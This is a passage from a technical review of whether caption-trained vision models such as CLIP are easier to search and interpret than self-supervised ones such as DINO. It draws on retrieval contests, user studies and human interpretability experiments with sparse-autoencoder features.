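*Multimodal learning enables chat-based exploration of single-cell data* (Schaefer, Peneder and colleagues, 2025) introduced CellWhisperer, which places gene-expression profiles and text in a shared 2,048-dimensional space. It was trained on 1,082,413 profiles, each paired with a short description. Some profiles came from bulk tissue samples, and others were averages over groups of similar cells. A language model wrote the descriptions from notes researchers had filed with their data, such as the tissue, disease and experimental method, so they can contain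 information that nobody could have worked out from the profile itself. By contrast, the model that wrote the captions for AION-Search was given only the picture.

Schaefer and colleagues mostly report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right item scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. CellWhisperer averaged 0.927 at matching profiles with their own descriptions.

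That is a good score, but somebody searching a large collection could still struggle to find the right item. An AUROC of 0.927 means that, on average, 7.3% of the wrong items rank above the right one. That is about 73 items in a collection of 1,000 profiles and about 7,300 in a collection of 100,000. However, a few very bad searches can lower the average score, and many samples have nearly identical descriptions, so a user would often be happy with one of the "wrong" items. Still, AUROC measures the whole ranking, while people usually look only at the top.

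The model also recognised cell types well without being trained specifically for it. In a collection of 483,152 human cells, it scored 0.94 for 20common types and 0.91 for all 177 types, about as well as three gene-expression models that had extra training on cell types. It mostly confused closely related types, such as "monocytes" and "classical monocytes". It scored lower on diseases, at 0.82 across 229 subtypes.

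Schaefer and colleagues also compared different wordings of the same queries and found that the scores agreed closely. But they warn that another wording may give different results, as it can with CLIP.

The researchers demonstrated the tool on a collection of cells from the human colon. The query "Show me stem cells" picked out a group of cells with active LGR5, a well-known marker gene for gut stem cells. The researchers then reached much the same conclusions by conventional methods, which required 400 lines of code, five specialised programs and an experienced bioinformatician.

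The tool probably saves effort, but this example is weak evidence that other biologists would find things more easily. The developers did both analyses themselves, on data from a study whose conclusions were already published, and the main text reports no user study. Schaefer and colleagues recommend the tool for early exploration and advise users to confirm important findings by other means.

### People searching against the clock

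The Video Browser Showdown is a yearly contest in which teams search a large video collection live, using tools they built themselves. In some tasks, the teams watch a short clip and must find it in the collection. In others, they get only a written description, which the organisers gradually extend. In a third kind of task, they must find as many shots as possible of something, such as a person riding a horse.

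Lokoč, Andreadis and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Video Retrieval in the Age of Effective Joint Embedding Deep Models*, analysed the 2022 contest between sixteen teams. The top seven all used CLIP or a model derived from it, as did two lower-ranked teams. Four others used different models that place text and video in a shared space. The remaining three teams finished last, and the survey of the tools describes no such model for them.

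Other differences may explain part of this ranking. Two of the bottom three teams had one member instead of two, and one of those teams used a virtual reality tool. The tools also differed in how they displayed results and whether they let users search for two scenes in sequence. But the teams clearly preferred to type. For the six teams with usable logs, text made up 70% to 97% of the queries for known clips.

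For the top three teams, between 43% and 49% of text queries did not bring the target into the first 1,000 results. But because they could try again several times a minute, the teams between them still solved all the tasks that began with a clip and nearly all that began with a description.

Searching by example sometimes worked better than typing a description. For CVHunter, the tool that came second, 43% of image-based queries placed the target in the first 100 results, compared with 19% of text queries. However, users often made these image-based queries by marking items in the results of an earlier text search, so the typed descriptions had also helped them find the target.

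Results also varied a lot between two people using the same tool. With CVHunter, at least one of the two users got the target into the first 100 results in 87% of tasks, and both did in 35%. For vibro, the winner, the figures were 87% and 52%. Lokoč and colleagues label these as results for the "better" and the "other" user, but they decided which user was better separately for each task, so the figures don't show that one member of each team was much better at searching.

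If two equally skilled people each have an independent probability p of getting the target into the first 100 results, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)², and the chance that both do is p². When p is 0.61, these are 85% and 37%, almost exactly the figures for CVHunter. The analysis also ignored everything a team did after submitting the right answer, which lowers the other user's figures. So the gap between users may have little to do with lasting differences in skill, and more to do with whose wording happened to work for a particular clip.

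Even when a query returned a correct shot, users did not always submit it quickly. In one task, a tool called VERGE ranked a correct shot 15th after 20 seconds, but the team never submitted a correct answer. In five cases where teams had only a written description, a correct shot was among the first 25 results, but they took more than two minutes to submit it. Users also rewrote queries when the right shot was already in the top ten.

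The tasks with written descriptions may make text search look somewhat more effective than it is in ordinary use. The organisers reviewed each description with six judges, who watched the target clip and suggested clarifications, and some teams pasted the finished text into their tools. Someone with a vague memory of a scene would have to describe it without that help.

Writing a good description is especially difficult when the user doesn't know the subject. For the 2023 contest, the organisers added a collection of underwater videos called *Marine Video Kit*. Truong, Vu and colleagues (2022) had put it together partly because most people lack the vocabulary to describe marine life. In a small test with 100 randomly chosen frames, they compared a novice's descriptions with those of somebody who had practised at the Showdown but was not a marine expert. With CLIP as the search model, the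 practised searcher's descriptions placed the correct frame higher in the results, by both average and median rank. The novice's descriptions did about as well as machine-written captions.

Truong and colleagues then used 4,000 machine-written captions to search about 40,000 frames. The target frame appeared in the first 100 results for only 6.6% of the captions, and in the first 2,000 for about 30%. That is much better than chance, which would give 0.25% and 5%, but of little use to someone who wants one particular frame. Many frames look alike, so a short caption often fits hundreds of them equally well.

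By 2024, the contest covered 2,500 hours of general video, 12 hours of diving and 105 hours of surgery. Schoeffmann and Nasirihaghighi (2025) explain in *diveXplore at the Video Browser Showdown 2024* that it also included questions to answer from the videos. The teams compete first, and then volunteers from the audience try the tools, usually on somewhat easier tasks. diveXplore, which had come 14th in 2022, now used OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, for both typed queries and similarity search.

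The spread of CLIP among these tools is good evidence that typing a description helps people find things. But we can't tell from this whether training on captions was necessary, because no team had the same people search one collection with both CLIP and a self-supervised model that had text added afterwards. AION-Search shows that the second approach can work, but it was tested only on a benchmark.

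### Looking through the results

After a query returns results, someone still has to look through them. Jäckl, Kruchina and colleagues (2025) studied this step by itself in *Evaluating Keyframe Layouts for Visual Known-Item Search in Homogeneous Collections*. They wrote descriptions of 50 underwater frames, used each description as a CLIP query on a collection of 84,309 frames, and kept the top 200 results. The target was missing from those results in 11 of the 50 cases.

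From these they drew 35 sets of results, 8 of which did not contain the target frame. Each of 49 participants searched all 35 sets for the target, which they could view again at any time, making 1,715 tasks in total. The researchers compared seven layouts. Four kept the order of the text search in some form, one grouped frames from the same video, and two placed similar frames next to each other. Similarity was based on colour in one of these two layouts and on CLIP's image embeddings in the other.

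| | Ranked, four columns | Ranked, eight columns | Sorted by colour | Sorted by CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time when the target was there | 25.1 s | 25.0 s | 32.3 s | 32.0 s |
| Time when it was not | 102.2 s | 101.5 s | 85.1 s | 78.8 s |
| Targets overlooked | 20% | 28% | 34% | 41% |

Sorting by similarity slowed people down when the target was present, mainly because it put targets lower on the screen than the text search had. The text search had put 63% of the targets in the first 20 places, and sorting by CLIP similarity moved them down by an average of 10.6 rows. For targets in similar positions on the screen, people were often faster with the sorted layouts.

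When the target was missing, however, people had to check everything, and sorting helped because they could dismiss a whole block of sharks or blue water without examining each frame. They searched significantly faster with frames sorted by CLIP similarity than with either four-column layout. Jäckl and colleagues suggest showing the best matches in their original order at the top and sorting the rest by similarity below.

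A target counted as overlooked if it appeared in full on the screen and then scrolled out of view. The layouts did not differ by a statistically significant amount in how often this happened, but overlooking a target caused long delays in all of them. On average, the task ended 45 seconds after such a target first appeared. Whenever a participant wrongly reported that the target was missing, it had been on the screen at least once.

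The layouts of winning tools at the Showdown don't show that one method is best either. The 2023 winner, vibro, sorted frames by colour, while the 2024 and 2025 winners grouped them by video.

People can also find pictures faster without typing anything when similar pictures are placed together. In *Evaluating similarity-based visualisations as interfaces for image browsing*, Rodden (2002) showed 16 people a photograph for ten seconds and then asked them to find it among 80 small pictures. They took an average of 4.3 seconds when a program had arranged the pictures by visual similarity and 5.1 seconds when the order was random. Seven of them never mentioned noticing that similar pictures were together, but they were also significantly faster with that arrangement. The program compared only the pictures' appearance and was not trained on captions.

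This was an easy task, because the participants had just seen the picture and all 80 candidates fitted on one screen. It shows that people can use an arrangement without any words attached, but not that they could search a collection of millions this way. More recently, Grötschla, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2024) tackled the problem of scale with *AEye*, which arranges more than 100,000 images on a flat map according to their CLIP embeddings. It shows a few representative pictures first and more as the user zooms in, and a search box takes the user straight to the best match for a phrase. They describe the map as intuitive, but illustrate this with an imaginary user and report no test with real ones.

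Rodden also gave volunteers digital cameras and photo software for six months. The software could search by typed notes or by visual similarity, and both disappointed them. On a scale from 0 to 6, their average usefulness rating fell from 4.0 to 1.6 for similarity search and from 4.8 to 3.0 for text search. One couple searched for pictures similar to a photograph of a birthday cake shaped like Noddy, a children's character. They got 582 matches, but not their other photograph of the cake. When Rodden later showed participants their own photographs arranged on the screen by similarity, several liked this better than the search, though they struggled to think of a use for it.

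A modern embedding would almost certainly find the second cake, and it would make typed notes unnecessary. But another reason the volunteers rarely searched was that they knew their own photographs and remembered roughly when they had taken them, so they just opened the right roll and scrolled.

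## Do people understand the features of caption-trained models better?

To find out whether people can understand a model's features, not just search its space, researchers show them examples of what activates a feature and then test what they learned. If training on captions makes a space readable, people should do better on these tests with CLIP's features than with DINO's.

### Choosing between two images

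Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), compared the interpretability of nine vision models, using 84 randomly chosen units from each. A unit is one of the network's internal outputs, such as a channel in a convolutional network. In each trial, a crowd worker saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then decided which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people took part, and 76,000 of their answers passed the quality checks.

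When the examples were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, whichever model the unit came from. Zimmermann and colleagues considered a difference of ten percentage points large enough to matter in practice, and they found no such difference between the models. People did no better with the newest networks than with GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

Two of the nine were CLIP models, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and the study also included ImageNet-trained versions of both. The CLIP models didn't stand out overall, but their later layers were easier to understand than their earlier ones. The correlation between a layer's depth and its score was 0.39 for the CLIP ResNet and 0.64 for the CLIP transformer, compared with 0.16 and 0.26 for the ImageNet versions. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that training on a very large collection makes later layers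 easier to interpret and earlier ones harder. Captions could also be responsible, but the comparison can't separate the two explanations because the CLIP models also learned from about 400 times as many images.

A score of 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because one test image was among the most activating in all of ImageNet and the other was among the least. When the researchers repeated the experiment with slightly less extreme test images, accuracy fell sharply for both the ordinary ResNet and the CLIP ResNet.

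Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), replaced the people with a program. It compares each test image with the examples, using a measure of similarity tuned to human judgements, and picks the one that looks more like the strong examples. Its average scores for the nine original models had a correlation of 0.98 with people's. Across 835 models, the averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91. Among the original nine, the caption-trained CLIP ResNet scored slightly higher than the ordinary ResNet and came second, while the caption-trained CLIP transformer scored slightly lower than the ordinary transformer and came last.

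### How far people get without useful examples

People can sometimes solve the two-image task without understanding the unit. For example, if the nine weakly activating images and one of the two test images all show corn, the participant can infer that the other test image is the right answer.

To measure how much this matters, Colin and colleagues repeated the task for two of the nine models but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, around the 25,000th of 50,000. People can learn almost nothing from these images about what activates the unit, so they should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for the ResNet-50, over 2,480 trials, and 53.6% for the vision transformer, over 1,840 trials. Both results are too far above 50% to be chance.

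The two baselines also differ, so the original scores for different models are not comparable. In the 2023 study, the ResNet scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Colin and colleagues point out that the order reverses when each score is compared with its own baseline, because the ResNet is 23 points above its baseline and the transformer about 26.

The reversal depends on how the correction is made, though. Suppose people understand a share k of the units and answer the remaining trials at the baseline rate b. Their overall accuracy is then a = k + (1 − k)b, which gives

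$$k=\frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

The ratio is 0.23/0.40, or 0.575, for the ResNet and 0.264/0.464, or 0.569, for the transformer. By this measure the two models are tied. The control experiment is therefore good evidence that the original three-point difference meant little, but it only weakly supports the claim that the transformer is easier to understand. It didn't include either CLIP model, so their baselines are unknown.

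### Pointing and describing

For their main study, Colin and colleagues designed two tasks in which participants couldn't find the answer by ruling out a wrong one. They compared six vision transformers: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and two trained on class labels, ViT-B and ViT-S. The models were about the same size, except for ViT-S, which was smaller. The researchers tested features from sparse autoencoders instead of individual units.

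The researchers wanted features that matter to each model and that cover similar content across models. They grouped ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 559 broader ones and picked one photograph at random from each. For every model, they fitted a linear probe for the ImageNet classes and used it to find the three features that contributed most to classifying each photograph. This gave 1,677 trials per model. The same feature could be important for several photographs, so the number of different features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B.

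In a pilot with 80 DINOv2 units, testing many features a few times each gave a more stable average than testing a few features many times. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for judging single features.

In both tasks, participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, a heatmap for each showing where the feature responded, and a synthetic image generated to activate it as much as possible. In the pointing task, they clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. In the describing task, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the checks on attention and understanding.

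The researchers scored each click against a heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the one the participant clicked, and let $p_\mu$ be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The localizability score is

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[8pt]0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the average value is at the 60th percentile, $p_\mu$ is 0.6. A click on a pixel at the 90th percentile then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3/0.4, or 0.875, and a click on one at the 30th scores 0.5 × 0.3/0.6, or 0.25. A click on a pixel with the average value scores 0.5 whether the feature responds in one small spot or across half the picture.

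Random clicking would usually score a little less than 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call the chance level. A random click is equally likely to land at any percentile, so its expected score is 0.75 − 0.5$p_\mu$, or 0.45 in this example. A feature that responds in one small spot might have an average value at the 80th percentile, because the spot raises the average above most of the picture. Random clicks would then score 0.35, so the formula doesn't favour such features when people are guessing.

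The descriptions received two scores, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the average cosine similarity, computed with CLIP, between a description and small crops from the nine photographs, cut out around the point where the feature responded most strongly. Mismatched pairs scored 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured with a separate text model. People can agree on a wrong description, for example by all naming the main object in the photographs when the feature responds to something beside it.

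### Captions don't separate the models

The table gives the median score for each model, with localizability multiplied by 100.

| Model | Learned from | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | class labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | class labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
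| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

CLIP and DINOv3 have nearly the same pointing score, and SigLIP and DINOv2 are nearly tied about eight points lower. The two caption-trained models average 75.6 on pointing, and the two DINO models average 75.3. Both pairs average about 0.26 on plausibility. Average agreement is 0.442 for the caption-trained models and 0.446 for the DINO models. SigLIP did not score above the DINO models, as both it and CLIP should have if captions made features much easier to understand.

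This is the most direct evidence against the claim that captions make the features themselves readable. It doesn't rule out a modest benefit, because it covers only two models of each kind, and the models differ in more than their use of captions. The thousands of responses make each model's score more precise, but they don't measure how much another caption-trained model would differ from these two.

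ViT-B, the size-matched model trained on labels, scored higher than the other four models on pointing, plausibility and agreement. Still, people learned something about every model's features. If the average value is at the 60th percentile, a score of 86 means the click landed on a pixel with a higher value than about 89% of the picture, and a score of 71 means higher than about 77%.

People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they did. They were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on pointing and agreement and second to last on plausibility. But in the two-image study, for almost every model, people's answers about photographs were more often right when they were more confident. Confidence may therefore help identify which of a model's features a person has understood, but it doesn't show which model is easier to understand.

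Participants in the describing task sometimes gave confident descriptions that matched the pictures poorly. This is a reason for caution about features that researchers find by browsing, as Stevens and colleagues did.

### Small spots and broad categories

If captions don't explain the ranking, some other property of the models must. Colin and colleagues found two candidates. One is locality, the degree to which a feature's response is limited to a small part of the picture. They measured it with a formula called Hoyer sparsity:

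$$H=\frac{\sqrt n-\lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt n-1}$$

Here x is the list of a heatmap's n pixel values, $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is their sum, and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. In a 16-pixel heatmap, a response at a single pixel gives (4 − 1)/3, or 1, an equal response at four pixels and none elsewhere gives (4 − 2)/3, or 0.67, and an equal response at every pixel gives (4 − 4)/3, or 0.

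Models with more local features scored higher on all three measures, with correlations of 0.91 for pointing, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement. When a feature is active in a small area, people can look at a definite thing, such as a wheel or a patch of fur, but when the activity is spread across the picture, they have to guess what the active regions have in common. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, which may be why it scored much better than DINOv2 on pointing.

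Hoyer sparsity doesn't depend on where the active pixels are, so four pixels in the corners of a heatmap have the same sparsity as four in a block. The researchers also measured how well the heatmaps compress, since grouped pixels compress better than scattered ones. Scores also tended to be higher for more compressible heatmaps, but only the link with agreement was statistically significant.

The other candidate is how closely a model's broad categories match people's. Researchers had previously shown people three pictures and asked which was the odd one out. When the pictures show very different things, such as a buffalo, a spider and some grass, the answer depends more on broad categories than on visual detail. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), a shorter paper on the pointing task, reports how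 often each model made the same choice as people, which would happen a third of the time by guessing.

| | CLIP | ViT-B | ViT-S | DINOv3 | DINOv2 | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice as people | 50.7% | 50.6% | 47.5% | 43.3% | 41.9% | 40.8% |
| Localizability | 79.7 | 86.0 | 80.3 | 79.6 | 71.0 | 71.4 |

The correlation between the two rows is 0.84. DINOv3 is an exception to the general pattern, since people could locate its features about as well as CLIP's even though its categories match people's much less closely. CLIP and SigLIP both learned from captions, but CLIP's categories match people's most closely and SigLIP's match least closely.

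How closely a model agreed with people about fine-detail similarity had no clear relation to its score. All six models agreed closely with people about which of two pictures looks more like a third, from 83.5% of the time for CLIP to 87.8% for DINOv3.

These correlations come from only six models. The longer study compares eleven properties with three measures of interpretability, and seven of the 33 correlations pass the usual 5% threshold. We would expect one or two to pass by chance, so the pattern probably isn't all due to chance, but a single model can have a large influence. Without ViT-B, the correlation between shared categories and pointing falls to 0.77, which is no longer significant for five models. On a second set of similarity judgements, the correlation for all six models was 0.71, which isn't significant either.

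The same problem makes the study's negative findings less certain. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to performance, partly because its correlation with ImageNet accuracy, −0.48 for pointing, wasn't significant. But with only six models, a correlation needs a magnitude above about 0.81 to be significant. The automated comparison of 835 models found a similar correlation between accuracy and interpretability, −0.54, which is clearly significant with that many models, though it measured units throughout each network instead of autoencoder features in the last layer. More accurate models may well have features that are somewhat harder to understand.

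The 2023 study casts some doubt on locality as well. Zimmermann and colleagues had also expected units with a concentrated response to be easier to understand, but in seven convolutional networks, the correlations between local contrast and people's scores ranged from −0.24 to 0.14. However, they compared units within each model, while Colin and colleagues compared averages across models, and Zimmermann's participants never had to say where a unit responded. Locality may matter more when people have to do that, although that wouldn't explain why it was so closely related to plausibility.

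One could train two models that differ only in whether the training objective rewards local features, then test how well people understand the features of each. Colin and colleagues also suggest training on human odd-one-out judgements, as researchers have done with DINOv2.

### Does the scoring decide the ranking?

The pointing scores depend on the method that produces the heatmaps. The main analysis used RISE, which hides random parts of a picture and records how the feature's response changes. Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with HSIC, which also alters the picture. ViT-B stayed first with 73.8, but DINOv3 and CLIP were close behind with 72.4 and 72.2, and both overtook ViT-S at 69.2. DINOv2 scored 64.9 and SigLIP 57.8. The advantage of label training is much smaller with HSIC, while the tie between CLIP and DINOv3 remains.

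A CLIP model scored the descriptions, and it might give higher scores to descriptions of features that resemble its own, or miss qualities that captions seldom mention. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so Colin and colleagues could not use it to check whether a description fits one of its features. Instead, they rescored all 4,470 descriptions with six other models that compare images and text. The table shows results for four of these models, including BLIP, which was trained differently from CLIP.

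| Scored by | ViT-B | CLIP | SigLIP | DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger CLIP | 0.224 | 0.213 | 0.194 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| SigLIP | 0.082 | 0.045 | 0.021 | 0.045 | 0.043 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.054 | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| BLIP | 0.396 | 0.316 | 0.264 | 0.372 | 0.370 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because each scoring model has its own typical range. ViT-B scores highest and SigLIP lowest in every row, even when SigLIP itself does the scoring. CLIP's small advantage over the DINO models nearly disappears when SigLIP or SigLIP 2 does the scoring, and the DINO models are clearly ahead when BLIP does. All these scoring models learned from captions, so they may miss some of the same things.

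Using whole photographs instead of crops made little difference. This matters for the finding about locality because small crops suit features that respond to small areas.

The choice of sparse autoencoder could also affect the ranking, since different autoencoders find different features in the same model. Chiaburu and colleagues compared DINOv2, SigLIP and a label-supervised transformer, using three types of autoencoder and three sets of images. A language model received captions of small parts of the images that activated a feature, along with how strongly the feature responded to each part, and wrote an explanation of the feature. It then used this explanation to predict how strongly the feature would respond to other captioned parts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

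SigLIP scored highest on all three sets of images with a standard autoencoder, but lowest on all three with one that picks features one at a time. The label-supervised model, whose counterpart did best in the human study, came last with two of the three types of autoencoder. So a ranking based on one type of autoencoder may not hold for another.

However, this automated score is a weak substitute for human judgement. Chiaburu and colleagues checked it with 16 people and only two features, for "branches" and "water". The language model also receives only captions, so it can't recognise a feature for something the captions leave out, even if people would see it at once in the pictures.

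Colin and colleagues used only one type of autoencoder, but they trained a second copy for each model from a different random start. When they kept only the features that reappeared in the second copy, CLIP's pointing score fell to 76.4 and SigLIP's rose to 74.3, while DINOv3 scored 79.1 and DINOv2 69.8. The caption-trained models still didn't consistently score higher than the others.

### Features and phrases the study left out

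Every feature in the study was important for sorting photographs into ImageNet's classes. This probably favours the models trained on class labels, which were trained on much the same task. It may also let people score well without understanding a feature. ImageNet photographs usually have one main object, and someone who ignored the examples and clicked on that object would often hit a feature that helps to classify the picture. A control group without examples would show how much this matters for each model, as the earlier control did for the two-image task.

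CLIP's more abstract features may have had little chance to appear, because a feature for Brazil or for accidents helps little in deciding whether a photograph shows a mud turtle or a traffic light. The results are therefore compatible with Stevens and colleagues' suggestion that training on captions gives CLIP some cultural and abstract groupings that DINOv2 lacks. But they count against the broader claim that the features CLIP uses for everyday objects are easier to understand.

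The study covers only the last layer of each model. This may have helped CLIP, since its earlier layers might have done worse, given the trend Zimmermann and colleagues found in their two CLIP models. But testing only the last layer may also have hurt CLIP, because the study tested patch embeddings. Kravets and colleagues, using labels borrowed from a language model, found that CLIP's most active patch lay on the labelled object far less often than DINOv2's. In the pointing task, however, CLIP scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2. Both results can be right, since people can learn from examples that a feature responds to the background beside an object, even if a borrowed label names the object.

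The features also came from CLIP's patch embeddings, before the final projection into the space that images share with text. The patch embeddings have 768 dimensions, while the shared space of a CLIP model of this size has 512. Supporters of caption training can therefore reply that the study tested the image network and not the shared space.

Participants also saw only pictures, whereas someone inspecting CLIP in practice can compare those pictures with phrases. The results fit the view that text only gives people another way to inspect the space well, because on that view CLIP should have no advantage when nobody uses the text encoder. But the study didn't test whether adding text helps people understand a space. It also didn't test whether training on captions leaves out details the captions don't mention, because a detail missing from the embeddings has no feature for participants to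 find.

A further experiment could settle part of this by showing some participants a list of matching phrases beside the nine photographs. For CLIP, the phrases would come from its own text encoder, and for DINOv2, from a text encoder connected to it after training. If the phrases improved participants' pointing equally for both models, adding text later would be as useful as training on captions from the start, at least for this task. If they helped only with CLIP, the case for training on captions would be much stronger.

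## Is it the language, the data or the labels that makes the difference?

The tie between CLIP and DINOv3 in the pointing task is hard to interpret because the public models differ in more than their use of captions. CLIP's training went through 400 million images 32 times, or 12.8 billion images counting repeats. The original DINO's training went through ImageNet's 1.28 million images 300 times, or 384 million. Later versions of DINO use far larger collections, but not the same ones as CLIP. These differences in data could hide an effect of captions or be mistaken for one, as may have happened with CLIP's "accident" feature.

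### Training both models on the same images

Liu and colleagues removed this difference by training a CLIP model and a DINO model from scratch on the same 10 million web images. Both models had the same network design and learning rate and were trained for 20 passes through the images, but only CLIP received the captions. Linear probes for the ImageNet classes did about equally well on both, so the two models were about equally good overall at separating everyday objects.

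The evidence that CLIP follows object type and writing while DINO follows colour and style comes from pairs of images with a similarity above 0.8 in one model and below 0.5 in the other. The published pairs are only a few illustrations, so Liu and colleagues added two small numerical checks.

For the first check, Liu and colleagues used pictures that each showed a different letter or digit. The pictures had an average similarity of 0.877 in DINO's space and 0.713 in CLIP's, which fits the claim that CLIP separates written symbols better. The second check used patterns such as grids and dots, which had an average similarity of 0.478 in DINO's space and 0.497 in CLIP's. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that DINO is more sensitive to visual patterns, but a difference of 0.019 on a small set of images is weak support.

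Probes for finer distinctions gave mixed results.

| Probe accuracy | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| Car models (Stanford Cars) | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flower species | 78.7% | 80.7% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that language helps a model distinguish categories that look alike, but the flower results don't fit this. One possible reason is that people selling or discussing a car online usually give its make and model, so the captions contain something close to the right label. Flowers often differ in colour and shape, which DINO can learn from the pictures alone.

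They also connected each image encoder to a language model and tested each pair on 20 sets of questions about pictures. CLIP's main advantage was in reading text, where it scored 47.5% and DINO scored 40.0%. With a different language model, this gap shrank to 3.8 points. Averaged over all the tests, CLIP scored 41.4%, DINO 40.7%, and a CLIP trained with SigLIP's loss 40.8%, so changing the loss mattered about as much as removing the captions.

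This is the best evidence that captions themselves change which pictures a model treats as similar. But Liu and colleagues didn't ask anyone to interpret either space. Groups based on object type might be easier to name than groups based on style, but people can also recognise a group of blue pictures at a glance. Running the pointing and describing tasks on these two models would test the effect of captions much more directly than comparing public models.

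### Choosing different pictures

A model can also get better at reading without captions. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models and self-supervised models on the same 2 billion web images, using DINOv2's method for the self-supervised ones. As in the smaller study, they connected each encoder to a language model and asked the combined model questions about pictures.

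The researchers suspected that the self-supervised models were learning to read from writing in the images, so they trained two more models on subsets of the data. One subset was the half of the images that contained any writing, and the other was the 1.3% that showed charts, tables or documents. All the models in the table had about 2 billion parameters and processed 2 billion images in training, so the model trained on the smaller subset processed each image about 77 times.

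| Training | Text and charts | Average of all question types |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images | 36.1 | 53.0 |
| Self-supervised, all images | 26.8 | 50.8 |
| Self-supervised, images with writing | 33.2 | 53.4 |
| Self-supervised, charts and documents | 40.4 | 53.7 |

When trained on the same images, CLIP was clearly better at reading than the model trained without captions. Training the caption-free model on charts and documents more than removed this advantage, but much of the improvement came from questions about charts. On one of the four reading tests, it still scored 29.4, below CLIP's 32.9. Language also had an indirect role, because the researchers used a model trained on images and text to sort the pictures.

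Larger self-supervised models, with 5 billion parameters or more, could match or beat CLIP's average score when trained on all the images. Fan and colleagues also found that the models' image embeddings came to be arranged more like a language model's embeddings of the matching texts, especially as the models trained on more images. An embedding space can therefore become more like a language model's without captions, perhaps because images and texts describe the same world.

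These results concern what a language model can extract from the embeddings after learning to use them. They don't show that a person could understand the features, and the models would still need text added before anyone could search them with typed queries.

### Robot movements with and without descriptions

Language can also reorganise embedding spaces for things other than still images. Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SALA*, trained a model to represent short videos of robots and people as latent actions, which are embeddings of what changes between a clip's first and last frames. The model uses the latent action and the first frame to predict the visual features of the last frame. It can do this partly by recording scene details in the latent action, so two clips of the same movement may be far apart in the space if their backgrounds differ.

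To prevent this, Jin and colleagues used short descriptions such as "grasp the cup". For each human clip i, they compared its description with that of every robot clip j in the batch and turned the similarities $s_{ij}$ into shares that add up to 1:

$$P_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

A second set of shares, $Q_{ij}$, comes from the similarities between the latent actions. Training reduces the cross-entropy $-\sum_j P_{ij}\log Q_{ij}$, which is lowest when the two sets match.

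For example, a batch might contain robot clips of grasping a bottle, placing a cup and wiping a table. If their descriptions have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 with "grasp the cup", a temperature τ of 0.05 gives shares of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The latent actions, with a temperature of 0.2, would produce the same shares at similarities of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2. The training therefore spreads the clips out while keeping the order of the descriptions' similarities.

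The researchers trained a second version without this loss but otherwise unchanged. They compared the two on clips of a simulated robot arm, which stood in for the human in this experiment, filmed in plain and randomised scenes. For pairs of actions, they measured how much of the variation in the latent actions depended on the action and how much on the type of scene. With language, the median share rose from 0.41 to 0.67 for the action and fell from 0.14 to 0.04 for the scene. A share of 0.67 means that replacing each clip's embedding with the average for its action would preserve two-thirds of the variation.

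The illustrations suggest a larger difference than these medians. For three pairs of actions, an algorithm divided 80 clips into two clusters, which matched the two actions exactly with language but separated the 40 plain scenes from the 40 randomised ones exactly without it. Jin and colleagues give no rule for choosing the tasks they illustrate, and they label one set of search examples as selected. The illustrated pairs can't be typical, because even without language the median share for the action was about three times that for the scene.

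Language also improved searches across different bodies. In simulation, when the search started from a clip of the other arm, the target robot's closest clip showed the same action 78% of the time with language and 41% without it. For real videos of people, the closest robot clip came from the same task 34% of the time with language and 4% without it, compared with about 2% for random choice. Comparing the written descriptions directly succeeded 55% of the time, so the latent actions captured only part of the useful information in the descriptions.

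The clips group by action, as expected, because the training rewards the model for following descriptions of actions. Still, the experiment shows that descriptions can change how a space is organised as well as provide a way to search it. But Jin and colleagues tested robots, not how well people understand the embeddings. The simulated clips also had scripted descriptions, so all clips of the same action had identical descriptions. These descriptions worked much like class labels, except that a text encoder also determined how similar the actions were.

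### Class labels as a small vocabulary

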